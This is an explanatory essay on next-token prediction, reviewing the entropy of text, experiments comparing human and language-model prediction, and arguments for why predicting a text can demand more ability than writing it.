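# Superhuman next-token prediction from human-level text, and what limits the agents a model simulates

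## What is a language model trained to do, and what is a simulated agent?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers build one by running a neural network over a huge amount of writing, most of it by people, and adjusting the network to improve its predictions. Many people conclude from this that a system that learns from human writing can be at most as able as the humans who wrote it.

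Silver and Sutton (2025), who both work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, defend a careful version of the claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating humans, taken alone, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks", partly because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so no existing text contains them. They also imagine that an agent trained to reason like the human experts of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms. To do better, it would have needed to interact with the world by running experiments and observing the results.

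In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, rejected the idea that a model trained to predict what people do cannot surpass human performance. He granted that, on the surface, this training looks like learning to copy people.

The dispute is hard to settle as stated because the claim combines three different things: the ability to predict a text, the ability to perform a task that the text records, and the abilities of a character in generated text. A network can have one of these without the others. Suppose it learns chess from the game records of weak players. It may predict very precisely that a beginner in a certain position blunders a third of the time. If it chooses its own moves by the same odds, it also blunders a third of the time there, so it predicts well but plays poorly. If someone has it continue a game between a novice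 and a master, the same network produces the moves of two players of unequal strength.

"The people who wrote it" is also vague. It could mean the typical author, the best single author or all of them pooled. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that language models already have capabilities beyond those of any one person. In one respect that standard is easy to meet, since nobody has read all of medicine, law and chess. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, under which a trained model transcends the experts who produced its data when it scores higher on a task than the best of them.

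### Tokens and log loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the tokens so far (the context) and gives a probability for every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. In training, the correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the document.

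The score is log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, and the overall score is the average over positions. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. The loss is one bit for a token given a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's internal numbers, called parameters, each intended to lower the average loss.

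Perplexity and top-1 accuracy are two common related measures. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. It can be read as an effective number of equally likely choices, so a loss of three bits is like guessing among eight tokens. Top-1 accuracy is how often the token the model rated most likely was the one that came next. It is cruder because it leaves out every other probability.

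The probability a language model gives a document is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. So although the model is scored one token at a time, a lower next-token loss means a higher probability for the whole document. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) explains this for models that learn from particle physics data instead of prose, but the mathematics is the same for any sequence.

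Log loss contains no term for whether a sentence is true, a proof valid or a chess move good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the people who produced the data had aims such as answering a question or singing a song, while the model is trained only to minimise log loss. Log loss also doesn't specify how the network should compute its probabilities. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, even though a person solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The essay gives the example of predicting line breaks. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that their model Claude tracks its position in a line with helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating these patterns. Nobody designed this method, which emerged because it lowered the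 loss.

### The entropy floor

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the text so far usually does not determine what comes next. For example, suppose a story has reached the words "She put the kettle on and made some", and that of all the texts that could open this way, half continue with "tea", a quarter with "coffee" and a quarter with "cocoa". The table compares a predictor that gives exactly these probabilities with one that gives "tea" too high a probability.

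| Next word | True probability | Loss of the perfect predictor | Overconfident probability | Loss of the overconfident predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
| coffee | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
| cocoa | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
| Average | | 1.5 bits | | 1.82 bits |

The averages weight each row by its true probability. The perfect predictor's average of 1.5 bits is the entropy of the next word, called the entropy floor because no predictor working from the same context can average less. The overconfident predictor does better when the word is "tea" but does worse by a larger margin in the other half of cases, so its average is 0.32 bits higher. Its perplexity is about 3.5, against 2.8 at the floor. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because both predictors have "tea" as their best guess and are right half the time.

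The general rule is an identity:

log loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true distribution

If p is the true probability of the next token and q is the model's, the entropy is the average of −log p and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p/q), both taken over what actually comes next. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p everywhere. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) calls it the excess entropy. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which doesn't depend on q.

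Neither term measures how able the writers were, or how well a person could have predicted the same text. The limit on prediction is therefore the uncertainty in the text, and whether people come anywhere near that limit has to be measured. Writing and predicting also make different demands. The author of the kettle story has to write only one word, and she may already know that her heroine drinks cocoa. The predictor does not have her plan for the story, and training scores it on its whole distribution over possible next words. This difference is why *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raises the question of whether the difficulty of predicting internet text is capped at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

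Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. If the next word is "coffee" and a model's loss on that single word is 3.32 bits, two of which are unavoidable, the loss alone doesn't show that split. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* notes that one would have to ask humans to separate the unavoidable part from the rest. Counting how often each word follows each context also fails, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use trained models instead, since each better model's loss gives a tighter upper bound on the entropy.

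They also measured how the floor falls as longer contexts reduce uncertainty. The remaining gap to the long-run value shrinks roughly as a power of the context length. The exponent was about 0.33 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, and about 0.27 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. At those rates, doubling the context closes about a fifth of the remaining gap for the stories and a sixth for Wikipedia. The fits cover fairly short contexts, so extrapolating them very far would be unwise, but they show that the entropy of a text depends on how much of it the predictor has seen.

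The floor also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested image models on a different photo collection from the one they were trained on. It interpreted the results to mean that even a perfect model of the first collection would have a loss on the second equal to the second's entropy plus the divergence between the two. Something similar should hold for text, so a perfect model of internet forums would not be a perfect model of private letters.

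### The simulator and what it simulates

To generate text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, runs the model again and repeats. The text this produces is called a rollout. Ordinary training on existing documents involves no rollouts, because each prediction is scored against the token that comes next in the document.

Whoever runs the program can change the probabilities before sampling, usually by setting a temperature. The standard method raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the kettle story keeps its probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and close to zero the heroine makes tea every time. The network and its log loss are the same in all three cases, but the text it produces differs. The other main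 control is conditioning, which means choosing the context, or prompt, so that the likely continuation is a particular kind of text or comes from a particular kind of author.

Rollouts often depict people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's models, a short story about two former colleagues. Linda wants David to recommend her for a senior job. David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to represent what each character wants and believes. But their goals conflict, so it makes little sense to attribute either one to the network that produced both characters.

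In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus called the model a simulator, meaning the rule that extends a text one token at a time, and called the things that appear in the text simulacra. A simulacrum that pursues goals, such as David, is a simulated agent. Many simulacra, such as a thunderstorm or a railway timetable in a rollout, are not agents.

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both a chess grandmaster and a toddler. A toddler's poor chess is not evidence of a flaw in those laws, and similarly, a wrong answer in a rollout primarily reflects the character who gave it. The comparison is imperfect because a network's parameters store a great deal of knowledge that physical laws do not contain, such as the rules of chess and the dates of the French Revolution. What a simulated agent can do therefore depends on the network as well as the prompt. Janus also argued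 that what a dataset can teach is not bounded by the most capable person in it, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Why a ceiling seems natural

The intuition behind the ceiling comes from an older technique, behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to act by predicting the recorded actions of a demonstrator. The Maia chess programs, for example, are networks that each learned to predict the moves of human players within a narrow band of ratings. Zhang and colleagues used three of them, from bands near 1100, 1500 and 1900, to calibrate their measurements. A perfect clone of the 1100 players would make good moves and blunders at the same rates as they do. Any departure from their play is an error by the standard of the training, and there is no reason to expect such errors to make the clone play better.

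Adding demonstrators does not obviously help. Suppose one player finds the right move 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and a model learns equally from both. If it matches the mixture exactly and samples from it unaltered, it finds the right move half the time, which is worse than the better player. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that such a model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

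I think of this as the best argument for a ceiling on task performance, but it depends on conditions that are easy to miss.

The proof assumes that every expert faces the same situations equally often, and that the model samples its choices from its predicted probabilities without altering them. Both conditions regularly fail for language models, because the people who wrote the training text covered different subjects in different contexts, and users lower the temperature and choose the prompt. The proof also limits only how well the model performs a task, not how well it predicts.

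### Base models and deployed systems

The ceiling claim applies most clearly to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Most systems in use in 2026 have been trained further. Developers format conversations as exchanges between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the network to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Anthropic summarizes this by saying that the user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". Marks and colleagues argue that this later training mostly refines a character the base model could already simulate. They are unsure how complete that account is, and leave open the possibility that the network has some agency of its own, separate from the Assistant's.

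Further training can also add information that no human author supplied. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, with a formal proving system to check its work. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence of what practice against a reliable checker can add, but we can't tell from it how well the system would have done by predicting human text alone.

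## Do language models already predict text better than people?

Language models already predict the next token on ordinary web pages better than people do, and even fairly small models from around 2020 can do this. The evidence is strong for naming the most likely token but rougher for assigning probabilities, because nobody can write down a probability for each of fifty thousand tokens. Much of the research on human prediction tries to work around that problem.

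### Guessing letters and betting on them

Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) reported the first measurements of how well people predict text, which he used to estimate the entropy of English. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics. He used text without capitals or punctuation, which left 27 symbols, the letters and the space. A subject read part of a passage, then guessed the next symbol until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. In a similar test, most mistakes fell at the start of words and syllables, where the text could continue in several ways.

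Shannon converted guesses into bits by noting that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. An exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage letter by letter from the list alone ("first guess, first guess, fifth guess" and so on). The passage therefore can't have more entropy than the list, and the frequency of each number in the list puts an upper limit on the list's entropy.

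The list doesn't show how sure the subject was of each guess, so the method gives a range for the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second guess is right the other 20 per cent. If every letter is an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If the next letter is instead certain at 60 per cent of positions and a coin flip between two letters at the rest, the guess numbers are the same but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon's formulas for the upper and lower bounds give these two values.

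For real English, Shannon took samples from a biography, *Jefferson the Virginian*. With 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the results bounded the entropy of the text between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Only the upper bound also measures human prediction. It is roughly the log loss of someone who assigns a fixed probability to each position in the subject's ranking of the letters. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, since each figure came from only a hundred letters.

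*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating the game as language modelling at all, on the grounds that the player tries to find the right letter and never has to estimate its probability. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had already found a remedy, which was to make the subjects bet. In their version, a subject divides some capital among the 27 symbols and gets back 27 times whatever was on the right one. Someone who spreads the money evenly never gains or loses. Someone who puts half of it on the right letter multiplies the capital by 13.5. In general, staking a fraction p on the right symbol multiplies the capital by 27p, so a subject who starts with one unit and bets on n symbols has

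average log loss = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂(final capital)

The first term, about 4.75 bits, is the loss of someone who bets evenly. The best long-run policy is to bet in proportion to one's probabilities, so the winnings give the same score that a language model gets in training.

Twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters from another part of the Jefferson biography. They could consult everything in the book before that point, and they spent about five hours each. The average subject's loss was 1.59 bits per character, the best subject's was 1.29, and the twelve pooled together reached 1.25. People often quote only the lower end of this range as the human score.

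### Language models on the same scale

For decades, machines did worse than this. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis opened a note by asking why humans were so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists a result of 1.77 bits per character for his own method, which looked for repeated strings in a million characters by one author. It lists 1.46 for the data compression of Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* had a crude letter-based model play Shannon's game to estimate where between the two bounds the true entropy would fall. It concluded that the entropy of English was probably below 1.0 or 1.1 bits, which no language model had reached at the time.

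A neural network later roughly matched people on Cover and King's passage. It scored 1.44 bits per character on the 75 characters with its parameters fixed, and 1.31 when it kept updating them as it processed the book. People and the network predicted the same text, which is rare in this literature, but 75 characters is a tiny sample. The network was also at some disadvantage because it was trained on modern Wikipedia, while the biography dates from 1948.

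*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has the best recent figures. It tested four open models, small by current standards at one to eight billion parameters, on tens of thousands of web documents. With 100 characters of context, the models' log loss per character was within Shannon's bounds, and so below the upper bound of 1.3 bits that he calculated from his subject's guesses. The loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable.

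Several differences make this a loose comparison with Shannon. The alphabet had 93 characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, which gives a predictor more to get right. The text was web pages instead of a literary biography, and the kind of text matters a good deal. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems had a much higher loss than web pages or Wikipedia, and that the loss on poetry did seem to level off. Shannon had noticed that people, too, scored somewhat worse on poetry, newspapers and scientific writing than on ordinary literary prose. The models may also have seen some of the web pages in training. Current models probably beat the early human scores, but a fair test would have people and models predict the same documents.

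### A direct contest at guessing the next token

Before anyone ran such a test on web text, published figures favoured people. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro gave humans a perplexity of about 12 per word, against 20.5 for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released that year. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the human figure to a 2017 paper whose subjects rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predicting words. The 2017 researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some weak models, then extrapolated far beyond those models to estimate a value for people. OpenAI had also published, without a source, a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a set of passages in which the reader has to supply one word that depends on the broad context.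 Shlegeris and colleagues think this figure was an educated guess.

In their own first experiment, each player on a website saw a random stretch of a document from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token. The site then revealed the right token and the player guessed the one after it. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, all paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time.

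GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also beat every player.

The human score is lower than the 80 per cent that Shannon's subject managed, but that subject was guessing letters rather than whole tokens. Once a reader has seen "breakf", the remaining letters are easy to guess. A player who has to name a whole token gets no such help, and Shannon's subject also made most mistakes at the start of words.

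Other measurements of human accuracy are also close to 29 per cent. Goldstein and colleagues (2022), whose neuroscience paper Shlegeris and colleagues describe as the closest earlier study, had people predict the words of a podcast transcript. The pooled predictions of fifty people were right 28 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One podcast is a narrow sample of English, and GPT-2's lead was smaller than GPT-3's on web pages. In a 1997 experiment, eight people filled in missing words with 26 per cent accuracy, although they could also read the words after the gap.

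### What held the players back

People are not used to predicting tokens. A model's vocabulary splits some words into pieces and treats a space as part of the token after it, and the players had not studied these rules. The website stopped them from entering strings that were not tokens, and the analysis left out the 6 per cent of cases in which the right answer was invisible, such as a line break. A player could still think of the right word and enter the wrong piece of it.

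Shlegeris and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tokens that were complete words, 62 per cent of the total, to see how much the splitting of words had affected the results. The gap between people and models shrank considerably, so the splitting may have lowered the players' scores a lot. But the filter also removes many rare names, which often span several tokens, and models have an advantage on these because they have learned how common such names are. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

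The GPT-Neo models may also have had an unfair advantage, because their training set, a large collection called the Pile, may contain some of the test documents. To check, the researchers measured the models' accuracy on passages from the Pile that were used in training and on passages that were held back. The smallest model was right 48.1 per cent of the time on the training passages and 48.3 per cent on the others, and the differences for the larger models were just as small. Memorisation therefore can't explain a lead of twenty points or more over people.

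Early practice seems to help less than one might expect. Seven players each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. But five hours is much less practice than people get in anything they are good at. The people whom programs beat at Go have trained for years and come from a large population of players, while nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that with enough practice some people might beat medium-sized models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones.

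### Estimating a person's perplexity

The second experiment tried to estimate people's log loss, which can't be calculated from top-1 accuracy. It used simple algebra to convert comparisons between pairs of tokens into probabilities.

Take the kettle story again. Suppose a reader thinks the next word is "tea" with probability 0.5 and "coffee" or "cocoa" with probability 0.25 each, and the word in the story is "coffee". Asking for the probability of "coffee" would give the answer away. One can instead ask how many times likelier each candidate is than "coffee". The answers are 2 for "tea", 1 for "coffee" itself and 1 for "cocoa". They add up to 4, and one divided by 4 is the probability of "coffee". In symbols, if h is the reader's probability, y is the token that came next and x runs over the whole vocabulary, then

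h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

With a real vocabulary, the sum has about 50,000 terms, which is too many questions to ask a person about one word. So the researchers used importance sampling to estimate the sum from a few terms. They drew candidates from a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which mostly produces plausible tokens, and divided each answer by the model's probability of producing that candidate. The division corrects for likely tokens being drawn more often.

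If the model shared the reader's probabilities in the kettle story, "tea" would contribute 2 divided by 0.5, and "coffee" and "cocoa" would each contribute 1 divided by 0.25. Every draw would give 4, so a single question would be enough. The more the reader and the model disagree, the more the draws vary. If the reader favours tokens that the model hardly ever produces, a short run of draws will usually miss them. The sum then comes out too small, which makes the reader look like a better predictor than they are.

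Each player read up to the first 120 tokens of a web page, then saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2. The player estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1 and 99 per cent. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 positions in the text. The calculation pools their answers as if everyone would assign the same probabilities, which is false but hard to avoid with so little data.

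A player who knows that the wrong candidate comes from GPT-2, and who thinks GPT-2's guesses are as good as the real text, should answer 50 per cent every time, which would reveal nothing about what the player expects to read. The researchers therefore weighted the points by GPT-2's probabilities for the two candidates. A player's best answer then depends only on how likely they think each token is to come next. This assumes that people play optimally, which the researchers call questionable, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

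People scored worse than the small GPT-2. The size of the gap is uncertain because the method can err in either direction. With only about ten draws per position, it tends to make any predictor look better than it is. In a test on language models whose true loss was known, using about forty draws, the loss estimates were at most 0.5 bits too low, and the reported gap between people and models was much larger. Dropping random halves of the players did not reverse the ranking, so a few bad players can't have caused the result.

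Part of the measured gap between people and models comes from calibration, the match between the probabilities someone gives and how often the events happen. A person could have good expectations about a text and still be bad at putting numbers on them. A player who thinks one candidate a thousand times likelier than the other can enter only 99 per cent, and log loss punishes errors at the extremes heavily. To make the comparison fair, the researchers rounded the models' answers to the same eleven values. When they rounded more coarsely, the models got much worse and the people hardly changed, which suggests that the players were not making much use of the finer steps.

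At 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's older bounds correspond to a perplexity between about 7 and 60 per token. The human estimate from the pairwise experiment was higher than that, as noted in its first write-up. But the average bettor in Cover and King's experiment, at 1.59 bits per character, corresponds to a perplexity of about 140, so a high figure for people is less surprising than it seems when compared with Shannon's bounds alone. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had a perplexity of about 12.5 on held-back passages of the Pile. The Pile differs from the text used in the human experiments, but it would take a very large correction to close a gap of that size.

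After reviewers asked for the extra checks, one author wrote that the original results had been slightly overstated, and was no longer confident about the comparison with the smallest GPT-2. In the abstract of their 2024 journal version, Shlegeris and colleagues give larger models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large, as examples of those that consistently beat people. This claim is safer, and even these models are tiny compared with those in use now.

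### Was it a fair contest?

One reader of the original online post rejected the comparison, arguing that people were given a much more complicated task than the model. The players had to look at a screen, work out what they were meant to do and report a conscious choice, while the model received tokens directly and its output was the answer. The reader argued that a fair contest would also give both sides the same data, computing power and senses, and that humans would then dominate. The reader also suspected that the brain predicts language far better than people can consciously report, because people at the time could read, write and do mathematics better than any language model.

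Another reader replied that a calculator doesn't have to read digits off a page, and nobody thinks this makes it worse at arithmetic. What matters in use is how well the finished system does the job. The researchers gave a similar answer to a different critic, who thought the quality of generated text would be a better measure. They wanted to compare people and models on the measure that models train on, even if other things might matter too.

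Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Humans learn far better from limited data. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, put a typical English-speaking child's experience at no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as much. But whether a trained model can predict human text better than the people who write it depends only on how well the finished model predicts, not on how much data it needed. If anything, the extra data explains why the model predicts better.

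The point about unconscious prediction is harder to dismiss, because no guessing game can test it. Reading speed offers some indirect evidence.

### Evidence from reading times

People read predictable words faster. Psychologists can measure this without asking readers to guess anything, by tracking their eye movements or having them press a key to reveal each new word. If a language model's predictions resemble a reader's, the reader should slow down on words to which the model gives low probability.

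For some years, models that were better at predicting text also matched people's reading times more closely. Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onward. They reproduced the pattern using reading times measured by key presses for articles and short stories, and by eye-tracking for newspaper editorials. In both collections, the match improved as models got better at prediction, then worsened. The words of a text are more predictable to the newer models than to readers.

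Memory seems to account for much of this. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" will expect "Tupelo" only if they remember that fact. A model trained on trillions of words has very likely learned it. In one analysis, proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and the mismatch grew with model size. Models trained on less text match human reading better, which fits the view that giving models and people equal amounts of text would remove much of the gap.

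Models also have an advantage within a single document. A reader halfway through a long novel may have forgotten a minor character from the first chapter, while a model still has access to every earlier word in its context. When researchers tested people and models on texts with repeated passages, the models gave the repeated words probabilities close to one, and people predicted them much less accurately.

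Reading times are a weak substitute for probabilities. A reader may slow down because a sentence is hard to parse, even if the words were no surprise. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" turns out to be the verb. Models show only mild difficulty with such sentences, possibly because they can keep several interpretations open at once. Oh and Linzen call the existing human data "very partial" and want new experiments. They argue from earlier studies and a reanalysis of existing data, and don't add a new contest like the one on web pages. Still, their evidence makes it less likely that readers make excellent predictions but fail to report them, since readers' eye movements and key presses suggest that text is less predictable to them than to a model.

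### Where people still did better

Shlegeris and colleagues note that one can construct passages on which humans predict the next token better than any language model of the time. Natural candidates are passages where predicting a word requires working something out. If a page sets out a mathematics problem and the next token is the answer, a person who can solve the problem will predict it with near certainty, while a model that can't will have to spread its probability over several answers. The researchers mention MATH, a set of competition problems, as a narrow dataset on which some humans still outperformed models. LAMBADA may have been another case, if OpenAI's guess about human readers was right.

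These examples date from 2022 or earlier and relied on inferences that models could not yet make, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Scheibner and colleagues found signs of a different weakness. With fewer than 100 characters of context, their four models disagreed markedly with one another, perhaps because some had not learned certain regularities of spelling and grammar. People might be competitive with so little context, but the test did not include them.

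Such passages hardly affect an average over web text, because most tokens depend on grammar, topic, style, stock phrases and facts rather than on a hard inference. Models are strong in all five areas.

### How GPT-2 could predict better and write worse

A model like GPT-2 could match or even beat people at predicting text while writing worse than they do. GPT-2's prose wandered and contradicted itself, and any competent writer could do better. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor gains from every clue to what might come next. Many of these clues don't affect how well the text reads. For example, a model predicts better if it learns how often a certain kind of website puts two spaces after a full stop, or which surnames are common in Ohio, but a human judge of its writing wouldn't notice that it had learned these things.

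Averaging adds to the effect. Suppose a model beats a person by a tenth of a bit on 99 of every 100 tokens and loses by five bits on the other one, where the right word depends on following the plot. The model is 4.9 bits ahead over the 100 tokens, so it has the lower log loss. But if the person was nearly certain of the right word at the token that depends on the plot, the model gave that word a probability of only about 3 per cent. When the model writes a story, it will almost always choose a different word at such a token, so the story will go wrong about once a paragraph. A reader will find the story incoherent, even though the model predicts text better than the person does.

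One critic of the original post drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The critic argued that the natural unit is the whole document, and that people are better at whole documents because an article by a human expert looks much more like real articles than anything the models of the time could generate. But this compares how well people and models write, not how well they predict. In prediction, a lower average loss per token already means a higher probability for whole documents. And if the standard is how closely someone's output resembles what people write, then people collectively set the standard, and no model could do better.

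## Why can predicting a text take more ability than writing it?

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it because a writer starts with information that a predictor has to work out. For example, someone who sets a puzzle usually picks the answer first and then writes clues that fit it, while a predictor has to find the answer from the clues.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was answering people who thought that nothing in training on human text would push a model to become more capable than the humans who wrote it. The post gives a series of cases, some of which show much more about real models than others.

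### Products of primes

The first case is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer can choose the primes first and only has to multiply them, but predicting the primes from their product requires factoring, which is much harder when the numbers are large.

Suppose an author picks two different primes at random from the 25 below 100, say 83 and 97, and writes their product followed by the primes, "8051, 83, 97", with each number a single token. A predictor that has read "8051" but can't factor it may do no better than give all 25 primes the same probability, so its loss on the first prime is log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. A predictor that can factor knows that the next number is 83 or 97, but not which one the author wrote first, so its loss is 1 bit. That bit is part of the entropy floor, because the order can't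 be inferred from the product. Being able to factor therefore lowers the loss by about 3.6 bits.

The line is hard to predict only because the product comes first. If the author wrote "83, 97, 8051", a predictor that can multiply would lose about 4.6 bits on each prime and nothing on the product, for a total of 9.2 bits. With the product first, a predictor that can factor also loses 9.2 bits, 8.2 on the product and 1 on the first prime, but one that can divide and not factor loses 12.9. Tom Shlomi pointed out in a comment on the post that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it, so the harder order is common in ordinary writing.

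Partial ability also lowers the loss. Neither prime can be more than 97, so both factors of 8051 must be at least 83, which leaves only 83, 89 and 97. A predictor that uses this and gives the three equal probability has a loss of about 1.6 bits. The last digit then rules out 89, because the product ends in 1 and 89 would need a partner ending in 9. For most products, size narrows the choice less. For 1643, which is 31 times 53, it rules out only six of the 25 primes. Small gains like these matter because training works by small adjustments, which makes it much harder to learn a skill that brings no benefit until it is complete.

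If each prime has 300 digits, a predictor that can't factor the product loses nearly a thousand bits on the first prime, but nobody knows how to factor a product that large on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky said that GPT obviously wouldn't manage it for primes of any significant size. He used the example only to show that no law limits the intelligence needed to predict a text to the intelligence of whoever produced it.

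### Hashes before their plaintexts

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. Computing the hash takes a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the original text (the plaintext) except by guessing texts and hashing each one. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. The page's author wrote each phrase, ran a program to hash it and pasted the hash in front. A model predicting the page sees the hash first and has to work out the phrase from it.

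Yudkowsky used this case to distinguish prediction from imitation. He compared GPTs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network could produce flawless pairs of a hash and its phrase by choosing the phrase, computing the hash and putting the hash first. A predictor can't do this because someone else has already chosen the phrase.

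A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* worked out what training would do to a model that used the GAN's method. If a hash uses 64 equally likely characters, a network that gives each one a probability of 1/64 loses 6 bits per character on every hash. A second network might instead pick a phrase internally, compute its hash and give that hash a high probability. It would generate matching pairs, but the phrase on the page is almost always a different one, so the network gives the real characters almost no probability and has a far higher loss. Training therefore favours the first network. When that network generates text, it writes a meaningless string and then an unrelated phrase. It predicts such pages better than the second network but imitates them worse, much as GPT-2 could match people at prediction while writing badly.

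A second commenter noted that hashing candidate phrases does help if the phrases are predictable enough. For example, if the plaintext is always one of four weather reports, a network that can compute hashes can hash all four. Its loss is then about 2 bits on the hash and zero on the report. Being able to compute hashes lowers the loss here because there are few possibilities to check.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that GANs were a helpful comparison. A GAN that had to continue a given text convincingly would have an even harder task than a predictor. If the text already contained the hash, the GAN would have to produce a plaintext that matches it, while a predictor can spread its probability over many plaintexts. The GAN's task is easier only if it chooses both the hash and the plaintext.

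### Polished text, invented words and mistakes

The other cases involve more ordinary writing. In one, the author has much more time than the predictor. A network applies a fixed number of layers one after another, so a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Yudkowsky mentions 200 as a rough figure for GPT-4. A person can spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, trying out rhymes and throwing most of them away. A poet might choose the last word of a line first and then write the line that leads to it. The predictor has to work out where the line is going without seeing any drafts.

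Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that people can also improvise rap battles. That weakens the example, but a mathematician could hardly improvise a proof that took months to find. A better reason for caution is that an hour of editing doesn't correspond to any particular number of bits. Editing can make a text harder to predict, but it can also make it easier to predict by removing slips and digressions.

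Yudkowsky suggests that the simplest case may be a person who makes up nonsense words on request, such as "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", which takes almost no effort. He then imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent, for a loss of only 2.3 bits on that word. He did not claim that any GPT could do this.

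Kulveit thought that only "weird and incomprehensible Gods" could, and that a mind with limited resources would be foolish to spend much of them on strings that someone has described as random. The speaker's choice may also depend on events in the brain that left no trace in anything they wrote. If so, even a perfect predictor could not give "mongo" a high probability, and the loss would not reward any extra ability. The example still shows how easy it is to produce something unpredictable.

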